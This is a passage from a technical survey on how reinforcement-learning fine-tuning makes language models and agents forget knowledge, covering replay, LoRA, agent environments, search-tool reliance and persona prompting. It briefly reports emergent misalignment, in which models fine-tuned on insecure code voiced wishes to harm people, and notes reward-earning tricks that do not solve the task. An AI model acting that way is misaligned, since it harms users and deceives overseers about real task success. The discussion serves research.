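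Qin and colleagues report that 21% of 1,275 reviews contained both correct and incorrect attempts, which they call partial regression. Chance could account for much of this. A model that solves a task 97% of the time has a 78% chance of succeeding on all eight attempts, which counts as mastery. It then has a 22% chance of failing at least one of the next eight, even if it has forgotten nothing.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that review works. Training runs from the same checkpoint reviewed the same mastered tasks either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. With longer delays, retention fell further below the level achieved by immediate review. This suggests that developers should review tasks often enough to catch a decline while the model still succeeds sometimes. Once it fails every time, new attempts provide no training signal, and only a stored success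 or a demonstration can help.

### Limiting which weights change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) protects the original weights in the most literal sense, by freezing them. It trains two small matrices, A and B, and adds their product to an existing weight matrix W:

new W = W + B × A

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they have 131,072 weights between them, or 0.8% as many. The rank of the update is then 16. Adding the product of B and A can still change every effective weight in W, but the changes must be a combination of 16 simple patterns. A developer can always recover the original model by removing the added matrices, but this also removes what the model learned through them.

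Ordinary RL seems to leave most of a model's weights unchanged, even when all of them can be trained. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after RL and found that only 5–30% of the weights had changed. The changes were nearly full rank, whereas LoRA allows only low-rank changes. When the researchers trained only the weights that had changed in the full run, they got almost the same model.

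Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the nearest values to 0.02 are about 0.00012 away. With a learning rate of 0.000001, which is typical of RL, one update moves a weight by roughly that amount, so the stored value would change only after about 60 updates in the same direction. SFT often uses a learning rate ten times as high and would need only about six. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity disappeared when they trained with 32-bit weights, while performance stayed the same. The sparsity is therefore a sign that RL makes small updates, not strong evidence that it leaves a separate store of knowledge untouched.

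Whether LoRA reduces forgetting depends on what it is compared with. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reports both effects in SFT and continued pretraining. A lower learning rate or a shorter run can have the same effects, so a fair test has to compare models that have learned the new task equally well. Such a test should be possible in RL, because *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., 2025) found that LoRA could match full training on mathematics even with a rank of 1. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit of information per rollout, so a small adapter can hold everything a typical run can teach. But the study compared the rewards the two methods reached, not how much earlier knowledge they retained.

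The evidence on retention is less direct. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models with and without LoRA, but they plotted the runs together, so the results don't show whether LoRA retained more at the same mathematics score. If forgetting in language models depends more on KL than on how far the weights move, as it did in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task, LoRA helps only if it also limits the change in behaviour.

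Which weights are protected can matter more than how many. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, protecting the weights that earlier tasks had changed most worked much better than protecting random ones. This is good evidence that selective protection helps preserve skills learned in earlier RL. To protect knowledge from pretraining, a developer would first need to identify the relevant weights, for example using the Fisher information that elastic weight consolidation relies on. LoRA is a sensible way to save memory, but a developer who uses it still needs replay and retention tests.

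### Choosing what to replay and how much

Which data to replay depends on what the developer wants to keep. To protect general knowledge, the data should cover subjects outside the training task. They should also resemble the data used in the starting model's most recent stage of training. If that model has already learned to follow instructions, replaying raw web text may weaken this ability, as the TruthfulQA results for InstructGPT suggest. General instruction data are a better match and usually easier to get, because few developers publish their pretraining data.

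The starting model's own answers are probably even safer to replay, since Chen and colleagues expect a model's own outputs to preserve its abilities better than internet text does. A developer who has already saved such answers to measure KL on general prompts can reuse the correct ones, but will probably need more for replay.

Stored successes are most useful for training tasks that the model solves only occasionally, because new attempts provide enough successes on tasks it has mastered. The developer should inspect some of the stored successes, since replay will also preserve lucky guesses and tricks that earned reward without solving the task. For an agent, the replay loss should cover only the text the model wrote, because otherwise it also trains the model to predict the web pages recorded in those attempts.

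The right amount of replay varies between runs. For SFT, 1–5% of general data is a reasonable starting point. For RL, it is better to start with a small coefficient and check the loss on general text held out from replay. If that loss keeps rising, the developer can increase the coefficient or the number of replayed examples. Longer runs also need a larger pool of replay data. Bethune and colleagues needed only about 600,000 pretraining tokens in one short run, but in longer runs a small pool repeated so often that the model overfitted it and forgot more of everything else.

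The extra cost depends on whether the model has to generate anything:

| Method | Amount replayed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| General data in SFT | A share ρ of all steps | 1 / (1 − ρ) times as many steps for the same amount of new data |
| Pretraining term in InstructGPT | 8 examples per RL episode | About twice the training time |
| Stored successes, Qwen3-8B on mathematics | 512 responses for every 1,024 new ones | About half as many responses again to train on, but none to generate |
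| ReMind | About 2% of tasks | No extra rollouts, but slightly fewer new tasks |

In SFT, if the amount of new data stays the same, a replay share of 5% adds about 5% to the number of training steps, and a share of 50% doubles it. In RL, generating rollouts often takes longer than training on them. If generation takes two thirds of each step, also training on one stored response for every two new ones makes the step about 17% longer. The relative increase may be smaller for agents, because they also wait for websites and other software.

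Replay can also slow learning, because part of each update goes towards keeping old behaviour. In the mathematics and programming experiments by Shen and colleagues, replay reduced attained gain by 1.6–6.1 points, although final pass@1 was usually at least as high as without it. Replay is more worthwhile in long runs, where forgetting has time to build up, than in short ones. A developer can check whether it is worthwhile by running short trials with and without replay, giving both the same computing time instead of the same number of steps, and comparing retention at the same score on the new task.

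## Designing agent environments so that background knowledge stays in use

An agent's actions determine what it sees next, and therefore which abilities it practises. The WebShop run described earlier had 128 rollouts per training step. If the agent opens a product description in 2% of them, two or three rollouts per step exercise its ability to read one. At 0.1%, only about one rollout every eight steps does, and the updates in between can still change the weights that the ability depends on.

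### Abilities the agent stops reaching

The original demonstration, in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), used networks with fewer than a billion parameters that played video games and controlled a simulated robot arm, rather than language models. The paper divides each task into "close" situations, which the agent meets from the start, and "far" ones, which it reaches only after handling the close ones well. An agent can start fine-tuning with good skills for the far situations and lose them before it gets there.

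Researchers pretrained an agent on Room 7 of the game Montezuma's Revenge and the rooms after it, then trained it on the whole game from the first room. Throughout this training, they tested the agent by placing it directly in Room 7. Its success rate there fell considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 by itself, but never returned to its original level.

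Small mistakes can have the same effect even if the agent was pretrained on the whole task, because errors compound over many steps. An agent with a 5% chance of a fatal mistake at each step reaches the fiftieth step in only 8% of attempts. Wołczyk and colleagues started with an agent for the dungeon game NetHack that had learned to imitate a stronger program. It scored about 5,000 points but rarely got past the first level. Ordinary RL made it worse, but when they added a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, it scored more than 10,000.

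That penalty, called kickstarting, compared the two agents only in situations the current agent visited. It worked best on NetHack overall but was poor at preserving the solution to a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon, which the agent seldom reached. Applying the same kind of penalty to stored situations preserved the agent's skill at the puzzle. Kickstarting failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot tasks, where it also pushed the agent to copy the original's behaviour in early situations that the original had never learned to handle.

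GRPO's usual KL penalty has the same limitation, while replaying saved answers is closer to the method that worked on the puzzle. The results are better evidence of how an agent can lose a skill than of how much a language model will lose, because language models start with much broader training and many of the RL runs described earlier caused little forgetting.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

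In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested language agents in WebShop and four other environments: SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and BabyAI (moving through a grid of rooms). They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts per task.

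| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The smaller model gained an average of 50.7 points in the environment it trained in and 3.3 points in the other four. The larger model gained an average of 41.5 points in its training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Some skills carried over between environments. After training on SearchQA, the agent's WebShop score rose by 18.5 points. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, whereas the trained agent searched for the key details.

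Training on BabyAI caused the worst loss, cutting the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI supplies at every step and could no longer choose valid actions without one. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 and slightly improved the larger model's results on TextCraft and ALFWorld, which don't supply lists either. Training on BabyAI with and without the list would show whether the list caused the loss.

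It is also unclear whether the agent lost any knowledge of products or only got the commands wrong. Asking it factual questions outside the shop would show which happened.

### Several environments, in sequence or together

Xi and colleagues then trained the larger model in one environment followed by a second, covering all 20 ordered pairs. Training in the second environment lowered the score in the first by an average of only 2 points. An agent trained on WebShop and then BabyAI still scored 86.4 on WebShop. The larger drops included TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA, and ALFWorld, from 92.0 to 85.6 after BabyAI.

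Scores were less stable in environments where the agent had not trained with RL. Each pair leaves three such environments, for 60 scores in all. Six of these fell by more than 10 points during the second stage, while none of the 20 scores from the first environment fell that much. For example, an agent trained on ALFWorld scored 72.9 on BabyAI, but 49.7 after further training on WebShop, below the original model's 67.0. Some other scores in untrained environments rose by similar amounts.

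The difference may have arisen because RL had made the agent's behaviour in its first environment very consistent, so small changes to the weights rarely altered its choices. Whatever the cause, still performing well on earlier RL tasks is weak evidence that a model has kept abilities it acquired only in pretraining.

Xi and colleagues also trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or randomly mixed. Both approaches gave similar final scores, and the order of the environments made little difference in the few sequences they tried, although the agents forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA in the long sequences. Mixing is the simpler choice when all the environments are available from the start, because the agent keeps practising all of them.

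### Knowing the right action and taking another

An agent can also state the relevant knowledge and still not act on it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this "knowing-doing gap" with a simple game in which a model has 50 presses to find out which of several coloured buttons pays best. They told Gemma 2 27B to use a standard algorithm called UCB, which scores each button by its average payout plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the model has pressed less often. The model had to write out the calculation and then press the button with the highest score.

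In 21.6% of steps, the model identified the right button and pressed it. In 58.1%, it identified the right button but pressed the best of those it had already tried, and in 10.6% it identified the right button but did something else. It therefore acted on a correct calculation only about a quarter of the time. (The paper says that 87% of the calculations were correct, but these three figures add up to 90%.)

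As defined, the gap is narrower than its name suggests. The best button already tried can differ from the right one only if the right one is untried, so in most of the failures the model didn't press a new button when it should have. That matters for an agent that needs to explore a website, but it doesn't show that models generally ignore facts they have just stated.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions with RL on their own reasoning, using the payouts as rewards. Both models lost less reward by pressing poor buttons. The smaller model tried fewer buttons at the first checkpoint than before training, but 12% more of them by the end. It also became less likely to copy the most frequent action in its history. Adding a reward for pressing an untried button worked better, raising the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses,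 RL raised the smaller model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win in every game, but the model needed a list of legal moves to play well.

They conclude that RL narrows the knowing-doing gap. The evidence is indirect, because their main results after RL measure exploration and rewards rather than the gap itself, and they come from smaller models than the one that showed the gap. GRPO also gives the whole rollout one advantage, so if an agent makes a correct remark about waterproof shoes but then buys canvas ones, training can discourage the remark along with the purchase. The reward can close the gap only if, in some rollouts, the agent uses what it knows to buy the right shoes.

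### Reasoning that stops responding to the task

In longer training runs, a model's reasoning can lose its content. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with half a billion parameters on simple games, and one with 3 billion parameters on WebShop. In several games, success rose at first and then collapsed. On a task with two payout options named after professions, the model initially reasoned about what each name might imply, but later repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap" because the model keeps learning from its own repeated text.

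The collapse had warning signs. In one run of Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the spread of rewards within each group fell sharply at step 40, but the average reward did not fall until about step 90. A sudden jump in gradient size usually meant the run would not recover. Training only on the half of the tasks with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse in Frozen Lake.

WebShop training did not collapse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model's strong prior knowledge of language and its high initial rewards. If they are right, pretrained knowledge helps keep training stable. But the WebShop model was six times as large as the others, which could explain the difference.

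In the box-pushing game Sokoban, reasoning also shortened from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. But length alone is a poor measure of what a model has lost. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on the easier BabyAI tasks, its average rollout fell from 625 tokens to 161 while it solved many more tasks.

A better test is whether the reasoning depends on the task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, split the variety in a model's reasoning into two parts:

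total variety = dependence on the task + variety within a task

Formally, these are the entropy of the reasoning, its mutual information with the input, and its entropy given the input. Developers often monitor only the last one. A shopping agent could keep that measure high by finding many ways to write "search, compare the results and buy the best match", without ever mentioning rain or waterproofing. Wang and colleagues call this "template collapse".

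To detect reasoning that ignores the task, they calculate how probable the model finds a piece of reasoning after each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning responds to the task, its own prompt should usually give the highest probability. With 64 prompts, this would happen only 1.6% of the time for reasoning that ignores the task. The test uses rollouts that training has already produced. In their runs, the reasoning became less dependent on the task before success fell. Across runs, their best version of the measure had a correlation of 0.39 with success, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative. The 0.39 correlation is strong enough to use the measure as a warning, but not to decide to stop a run.

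Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the relative size of the terms in each update. When every rollout in a group earns a similar reward, the task reward contributes little, but the KL penalty and any bonus for varied output still change the model. They treat both as pushing the model to ignore its input. This seems more convincing for the bonus, because the KL penalty pulls the model towards a starting model whose reasoning does depend on the input.

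One remedy is to rank tasks by the variance of their rewards and train only on the highest-ranked tasks that together account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. With GRPO, this raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on Frozen Lake from 70.9% to 67.9%. The filter also excludes tasks the agent always solves, so developers who use it should still review mastered tasks from time to time.

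### Search tools and stored knowledge

RL can teach an agent with a search tool to look up even facts it already knows. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL to answer questions using a search engine. The model searched on every question, although it could answer 27.6% of them from memory when told to do so. A model trained with RL but without a search engine also answered 27.6%. Training with search therefore seems to have left recall about as good as training without it, though the comparison doesn't include the model before training.

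Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, tracked the change during training. When they rewarded only correct answers, rollouts without a search had almost disappeared by step 50, and eventually about half of all searches came after the agent had already found enough evidence. The agent had stopped relying on its memory, even though the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Some of that rise may come from memorised training answers, but there is no sign that the search tool was erasing facts.

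Charging the agent for each search seems an obvious solution. If it answers correctly with probability p from memory and q after a search that costs c, searching pays when

q − p > c

With a penalty of c = 0.1 per search, the agent should search if that raises its chance of answering correctly from 10% to 60%, but not from 90% to 95%. But when Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty to each search, accuracy was lower than without one, and training collapsed around step 250 as the agent stopped making searches it needed.

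GRPO's normalisation may be part of the cause. When every attempt fails, it magnifies small penalties, including the one for invalid actions. If seven of eight failed attempts searched and one didn't, the update strongly reinforces the one that didn't, even though the model can't answer this kind of question from memory.

Tang and colleagues propose penalizing searches only in fully correct attempts, and only after ordinary training has stopped improving accuracy. For each question, the current model makes some attempts with the search engine and some without. If enough attempts without it succeed, the method penalizes every search. If none do but some attempts with it succeed, the method penalizes only searches beyond the fewest used in any successful attempt. In unclear cases, it penalizes no searches. Across seven tests, their 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 48.7% accuracy with 0.97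 searches per question, compared with 42.9% and 1.25 for Search-R1. Another method, HiPRAG, reached 49.8% but used 2.19 searches per question.

Lin and colleagues first train the model to answer each question both with and without search, then train it to predict whether its memory is good enough. They do not penalize searches. This method reduced unnecessary searches but slightly lowered accuracy. It also rewards recall separately, so the model keeps practising it.

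Agents can also err by guessing or inventing an answer when they should look for evidence. Xi and colleagues found that such errors made up more than a fifth of failures on SearchQA. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on 366 hard questions for which some had found the key evidence and others hadn't. Those that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. On questions like these, memory can rarely replace a search, but it may help an agent write a better query. When agents disagreed, the correct ones made 14 fewer searches on average and found more of the evidence, though the study can't separate the effects of background knowledge and search skill.

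Other search benchmarks depend much more on memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested several leading agents without tools and found that MiniMax M2.5 still scored 44.5 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. Search added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 20.4 without tools but gained 49.4 points with them, so the two models' scores with tools were within 4 points of each other. Measuring only performance with tools could therefore miss a large loss of recall.

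Testing the agent on the same questions with and without tools would reveal such a loss. The comparison also shows how often the agent answers correctly from memory but incorrectly after searching, which neither accuracy figure alone would show. This can happen when the agent relies on an unreliable page instead of its own correct recall.

### Choosing the environments

The best-supported choice is to train in several environments, preferably mixed together. Xi and colleagues provide direct evidence that this keeps performance high across all of them, but not that it preserves knowledge of unrelated facts. To preserve that knowledge, the mixture should include some ordinary questions without tools. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) uses a related two-stage approach. The first stage is search training, and the second combines search training with distillation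 in several other domains to recover general performance.

There is less evidence for varying the interface. A developer could show the same shop with and without a list of actions, rename its buttons or change the page layout, so that no single format always works. The BabyAI result is a reason to try this, but none of these studies changed only the interface and measured retention. The closest evidence is from *RAGEN*, where Wang and colleagues spread a fixed number of rollouts over more Sokoban puzzles. When they used 4 attempts per puzzle instead of 32, success on a version with unfamiliar symbols rose from 20.2% to 25.4%. With only 256 test puzzles, this difference could easily be due to chance.

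Ordering training tasks from easy to hard has direct but mixed support. Xi and colleagues found that this order beat random mixing in seven of ten combinations of model and environment, but the average gain across all ten was only 0.6 points. The three exceptions were in WebShop and SearchQA, the two environments they classify as requiring world knowledge. Easy-to-hard ordering is therefore worth trying when the agent rarely succeeds at first, but it isn't a dependable way to protect knowledge.

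Agents can also learn how an environment works before they learn to earn rewards in it. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained models to predict what the environment would return after each action, using RL to reward predictions with the right meaning. Adding this stage before ordinary RL raised success on ALFWorld from 81.0% to 87.9%. Teaching the same predictions with SFT lowered success from 13.0% before any training to 2.8%, though later RL raised it to 80.4%. These results are for the training task, so they support the method as a way to learn an environment, and the choice between RL and SFT made a large difference.

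Rewarding agents for using background knowledge is a reasonable idea, but no one has directly tested it. The shopping tasks could come in pairs, one asking for "waterproof" shoes and the other for shoes that are "good in rain". Only the second requires the agent to connect rain with waterproofing, so a widening gap between the two scores would suggest that it is losing that knowledge or no longer using it. The tasks also need to be hard enough that buying the first result often fails, but not so hard that every attempt fails.

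Wołczyk and colleagues' work suggests another untested option for language agents, beginning some rollouts partway through a task. A developer could save product pages the agent reached early in training and start a small share of rollouts from them. The agent would then keep practising reading descriptions even if it had stopped opening them. Replaying old successes serves a similar purpose but trains the agent on stored actions. Starting from a saved page instead lets the current agent try again and learn from its mistakes.

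Developers should test retention after each training stage, because a later stage can hide or worsen an earlier loss. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar need to protect earlier abilities in agents that improve by having a model rewrite their instructions and workflow, without changing any weights. After adapting to complex customer-service tasks, agents with no safeguard solved 41.8% of simple tasks, compared with 52.8% for agents whose rewrites had to respect earlier successful behaviour. For RL agents, each round of tests should include the environments already used in training, at least one kept out of training, and factual questions with the tools switched off. If a score falls, the developer can return to the last good checkpoint or change the training mixture before the next stage.

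## Calling up expertise with role-play and self-prompting

An agent may know which materials keep out rain but not use that knowledge when it writes a search query. A developer can try to draw out such knowledge without changing any weights, by telling the model to answer as an expert or by asking it to write down relevant facts before it acts. Researchers have tested expert personas many times and found that they change a model's writing style much more reliably than its accuracy. Asking for facts first has a better rationale, but fewer recent studies have tested it.

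### Why naming an expert might help

A pretrained model has learned to predict text by many kinds of author, and the start of a document often shows who is writing. In simplified form:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(author | prompt) × P(answer | author, prompt)

A pretrained model's prediction is a sum over the kinds of author who might be writing, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the model reads a question about shoes for wet weather and gives a 5% chance that a footwear specialist is writing the reply and a 95% chance that an ordinary shopper is. If specialists recommend a waterproof membrane 60% of the time and shoppers 5% of the time, the model recommends one about 8% of the time. If the prompt says that a footwear engineer is replying, and this raises the specialist's share to 80%, the probability of the recommendation rises to 49%. The prompt does this by changing whose knowledge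 the model draws on, without adding any facts about shoes.

Under the same formula, a persona may do little for a modern assistant. If post-training has already raised the specialist's share to 80%, a prompt that raises it to 90% adds only five or six points. A persona also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. People who open by announcing their expertise are not always experts, so the model may associate such openings more with a confident tone than with correct answers.

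### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic apply this idea to post-training and credit the idea to earlier writers. In their account, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to.

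The formal statement appears in the forum version, *the persona selection model*. Pretraining gives the model a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and each training example then counts as evidence about which is right. After an example with input x and output y:

new P(persona) ∝ old P(persona) × P(y | x, persona)

Personas that would probably have written y become more likely. The result is still a distribution over personas, so a later prompt can shift it again. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said there were 38 US states. The persona selection model explains this because most people who used those names lived then.

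If this account is right, some of the expertise that seems to disappear during RL is still in the weights, and the model has only stopped simulating the characters who would use it. Some evidence suggests that personas survive post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions taken from early in pretraining still changed the same traits in the post-trained model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) planted a desired persona in the pretraining data. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training, as one would expect if post-training selects among personas that already exist.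 But both studies measured traits and values, so they don't show that a persona's factual knowledge also survives.

The account also allows for new skills. No one in the pretraining data knew Anthropic's format for calling tools, for example, so post-training has to teach it. Marks and colleagues say the model learns that the Assistant knows the format. That is reasonable, but it means a new skill can't count as evidence against the account.

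### Objections to the persona selection model

In the comments on *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that much of the evidence would have seemed to fit the theory whatever the results had been. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by treating inserted security flaws as evidence of a malicious author. The reader replied that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory could equally have predicted a careless but friendly model. A co-author answered that the training examples add flaws for no apparent reason, unlike ordinary carelessness, and that it would be much harder for the theory to explain the opposite of the bird-name result.

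The theory could hold despite the point about careless programmers. Suppose 1% of programmers are malicious and put such flaws in half of their programs, while the rest do so in 5%. One flawed program raises the probability that its author is malicious to only 9%, but three in a row by the same author raise it to 91%. A large training set in which every program is flawed could therefore be evidence of malice even though most flawed programs are accidents. But these numbers are invented, and a third kind of programmer who is always careless would fit the data just as well. The reader's request for predictions made in advance is fair.

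A more important objection for agents is that RL pushes a model towards whatever strategies earn reward, whether or not any human-like persona would use them. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* makes this argument and offers unreadable reasoning as evidence. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* adds that much of what a reasoning model does, such as generating several answers and choosing the best, has little to do with character. It also points out that pretraining data contains no examples of authors with superhuman abilities, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate.

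Marks and colleagues accept that a large increase in post-training could make their account less accurate, although they had not noticed this during 2025. They also cite an experiment in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn new abilities from scratch. The account is probably more useful for predicting an assistant's manner and default behaviour than for predicting which skills an agent will gain or lose in a long RL run.

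### The methods

The prompts below show how a developer might apply each method to the shopping agent.

| Method | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| Role-play | You are a buyer for an outdoor-shoe shop. Find shoes for someone who walks to work in the rain. |
| ExpertPrompting | Describe, in the second person, the expert best suited to this request. (The description then goes in front of the request.) |
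| Several experts in one response | Have a shoe designer, a physiotherapist and a bargain hunter discuss this request and agree on a search query. |
| Recalling facts | List what you know about which shoe materials keep out water. Then write the query. |
| Recalling principles | What makes any piece of clothing waterproof? Use your answer to choose between these products. |
| Recalling similar problems | Describe three similar requests and how to meet each one. Then deal with this one. |

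The last three are forms of self-prompting, because the model writes the text meant to help it. ExpertPrompting is too, since the model writes its own persona. The original ExpertPrompting prompt contains a few worked examples. The one for a question about deforestation describes an environmental scientist who has studied biodiversity, soil and water and whose work has influenced policy.

These methods date from 2022 and 2023, and their early results were often impressive. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023), Kong and colleagues used role-play to raise ChatGPT's accuracy on algebra word problems from 53.5% to 63.8%. They thought it worked by prompting the model to reason step by step, which current reasoning models do without being asked. *Take a Step Back* (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 state the relevant principle first, which improved its scores by 7 points on physics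 questions and 11 points on chemistry questions. Solo Performance Prompting (2023), in which the model simulates several experts, helped GPT-4 but not the weaker models tested. These gains may not carry over to models trained since.

Recalling facts works differently from naming an expert because it adds text to the context that the model can use in the rest of its answer. Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions correctly without help. When asked to recall facts first, it recalls a correct and relevant fact 70% of the time, a false one 10% of the time and nothing useful 20% of the time. If its accuracy in those three cases is 90%, 10% and 50%, its overall accuracy rises to 74%. But if it recalls correct and false facts equally often, 40% of the time each, its accuracy stays at 50%. Recall prompts should therefore help most with facts the model can recall fairly reliably but doesn't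 use without prompting.

The best recent evidence for this comes from the experiments described earlier, in which models recalled facts better when they reasoned first or worked through a hierarchy. None of those experiments tested whether a general instruction to list relevant facts helps an agent trained with RL.

### Tests on factual questions

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of personas. It tested open models from four families on 2,410 MMLU questions, using 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". No role did significantly better than having no role, and some did worse. Roles from the same field as the question did slightly better than other roles. Telling the model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was.

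Choosing the best role separately for each question would have raised accuracy substantially, but Zheng and colleagues found no reliable way to choose it in advance. Even a trained classifier often did no better than picking at random. The potential gain is also partly an illusion, because with enough roles one is likely to be right by chance. Pass@k at large k is misleading on multiple-choice tests for the same reason. If each role had only a 2% chance of correcting a given wrong answer, and the roles were independent, at least one of the 162 would succeed 96% of the time.

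Personas affect how models answer. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared a different set of 162 personas with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". In all seven models and five datasets, answers varied more between personas than between rewordings. In *Principled Personas* (2025), expert personas often raised scores or left them unchanged, and occasionally lowered them. Irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour often lowered scores, even in the largest models.

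Basil and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on six models in *Playing Pretend*, a report from the Wharton business school, using harder, graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Matching the expert persona to the subject made no significant difference, except in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, generally lowered accuracy. An expert persona thus doesn't add to a model's knowledge, though a persona can lead the model to use less of it.

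Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, reported that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. They suggest that a persona shifts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall.

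The scoring method allows another explanation. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave the letters A, B, C and D immediately after each question, so it could not reason first. A persona could change those probabilities without affecting what the model knows. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B make this seem likely. With a long description of a helpful assistant, its score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a mixed group of other subjects fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%. It is hard to believe that the model suddenly lost nearly all its knowledge of social science, but a new bias toward one letter would produce a score about that low. The experiment is good evidence that personas can disrupt multiple-choice scoring in small models, but weaker evidence that they block access to facts.

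Personas were more useful on some other tasks. A long description of a "safety monitor" raised the share of jailbreak attempts that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%, but the test had only 79 prompts, so this is a gain of 14 refusals. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations from 1 to 10, long personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Each category has only ten questions, and changes of this size are often within the margins of error that Hu and colleagues report.

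They conclude that personas help with skills learned in post-training and harm those learned in pretraining. This division seems partly made to fit the results. Science answers rely on pretrained knowledge as much as humanities answers do, yet they classify science as a post-training skill because a persona helps the model format its answers.

Two of the models had learned to reason through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For these, nearly any persona raised reasoning and coding scores, and a matching expert helped little or no more than an irrelevant one. Hu and colleagues think that any extra text in the prompt encouraged the models to reason for longer. But with randomly chosen personas, the Llama-based model's average MT-Bench score rose from 6.51 to 6.75, while the Qwen-based model's fell from 6.78 to 6.73, and both models did worse on MMLU. Because these models learned to reason through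 SFT, they may not respond to personas as a model trained directly with RL would.

### Tests on open-ended tasks

Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a persona improves advice or professional writing. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The prompt contained no role, a general expert role, or a role that software chose from 38 detailed descriptions. The table shows some of the average scores. The last row is for their best selection method, in which a search produced a shortlist and a language model picked from it.

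| Prompt | Accuracy | Expert depth | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Selected role | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

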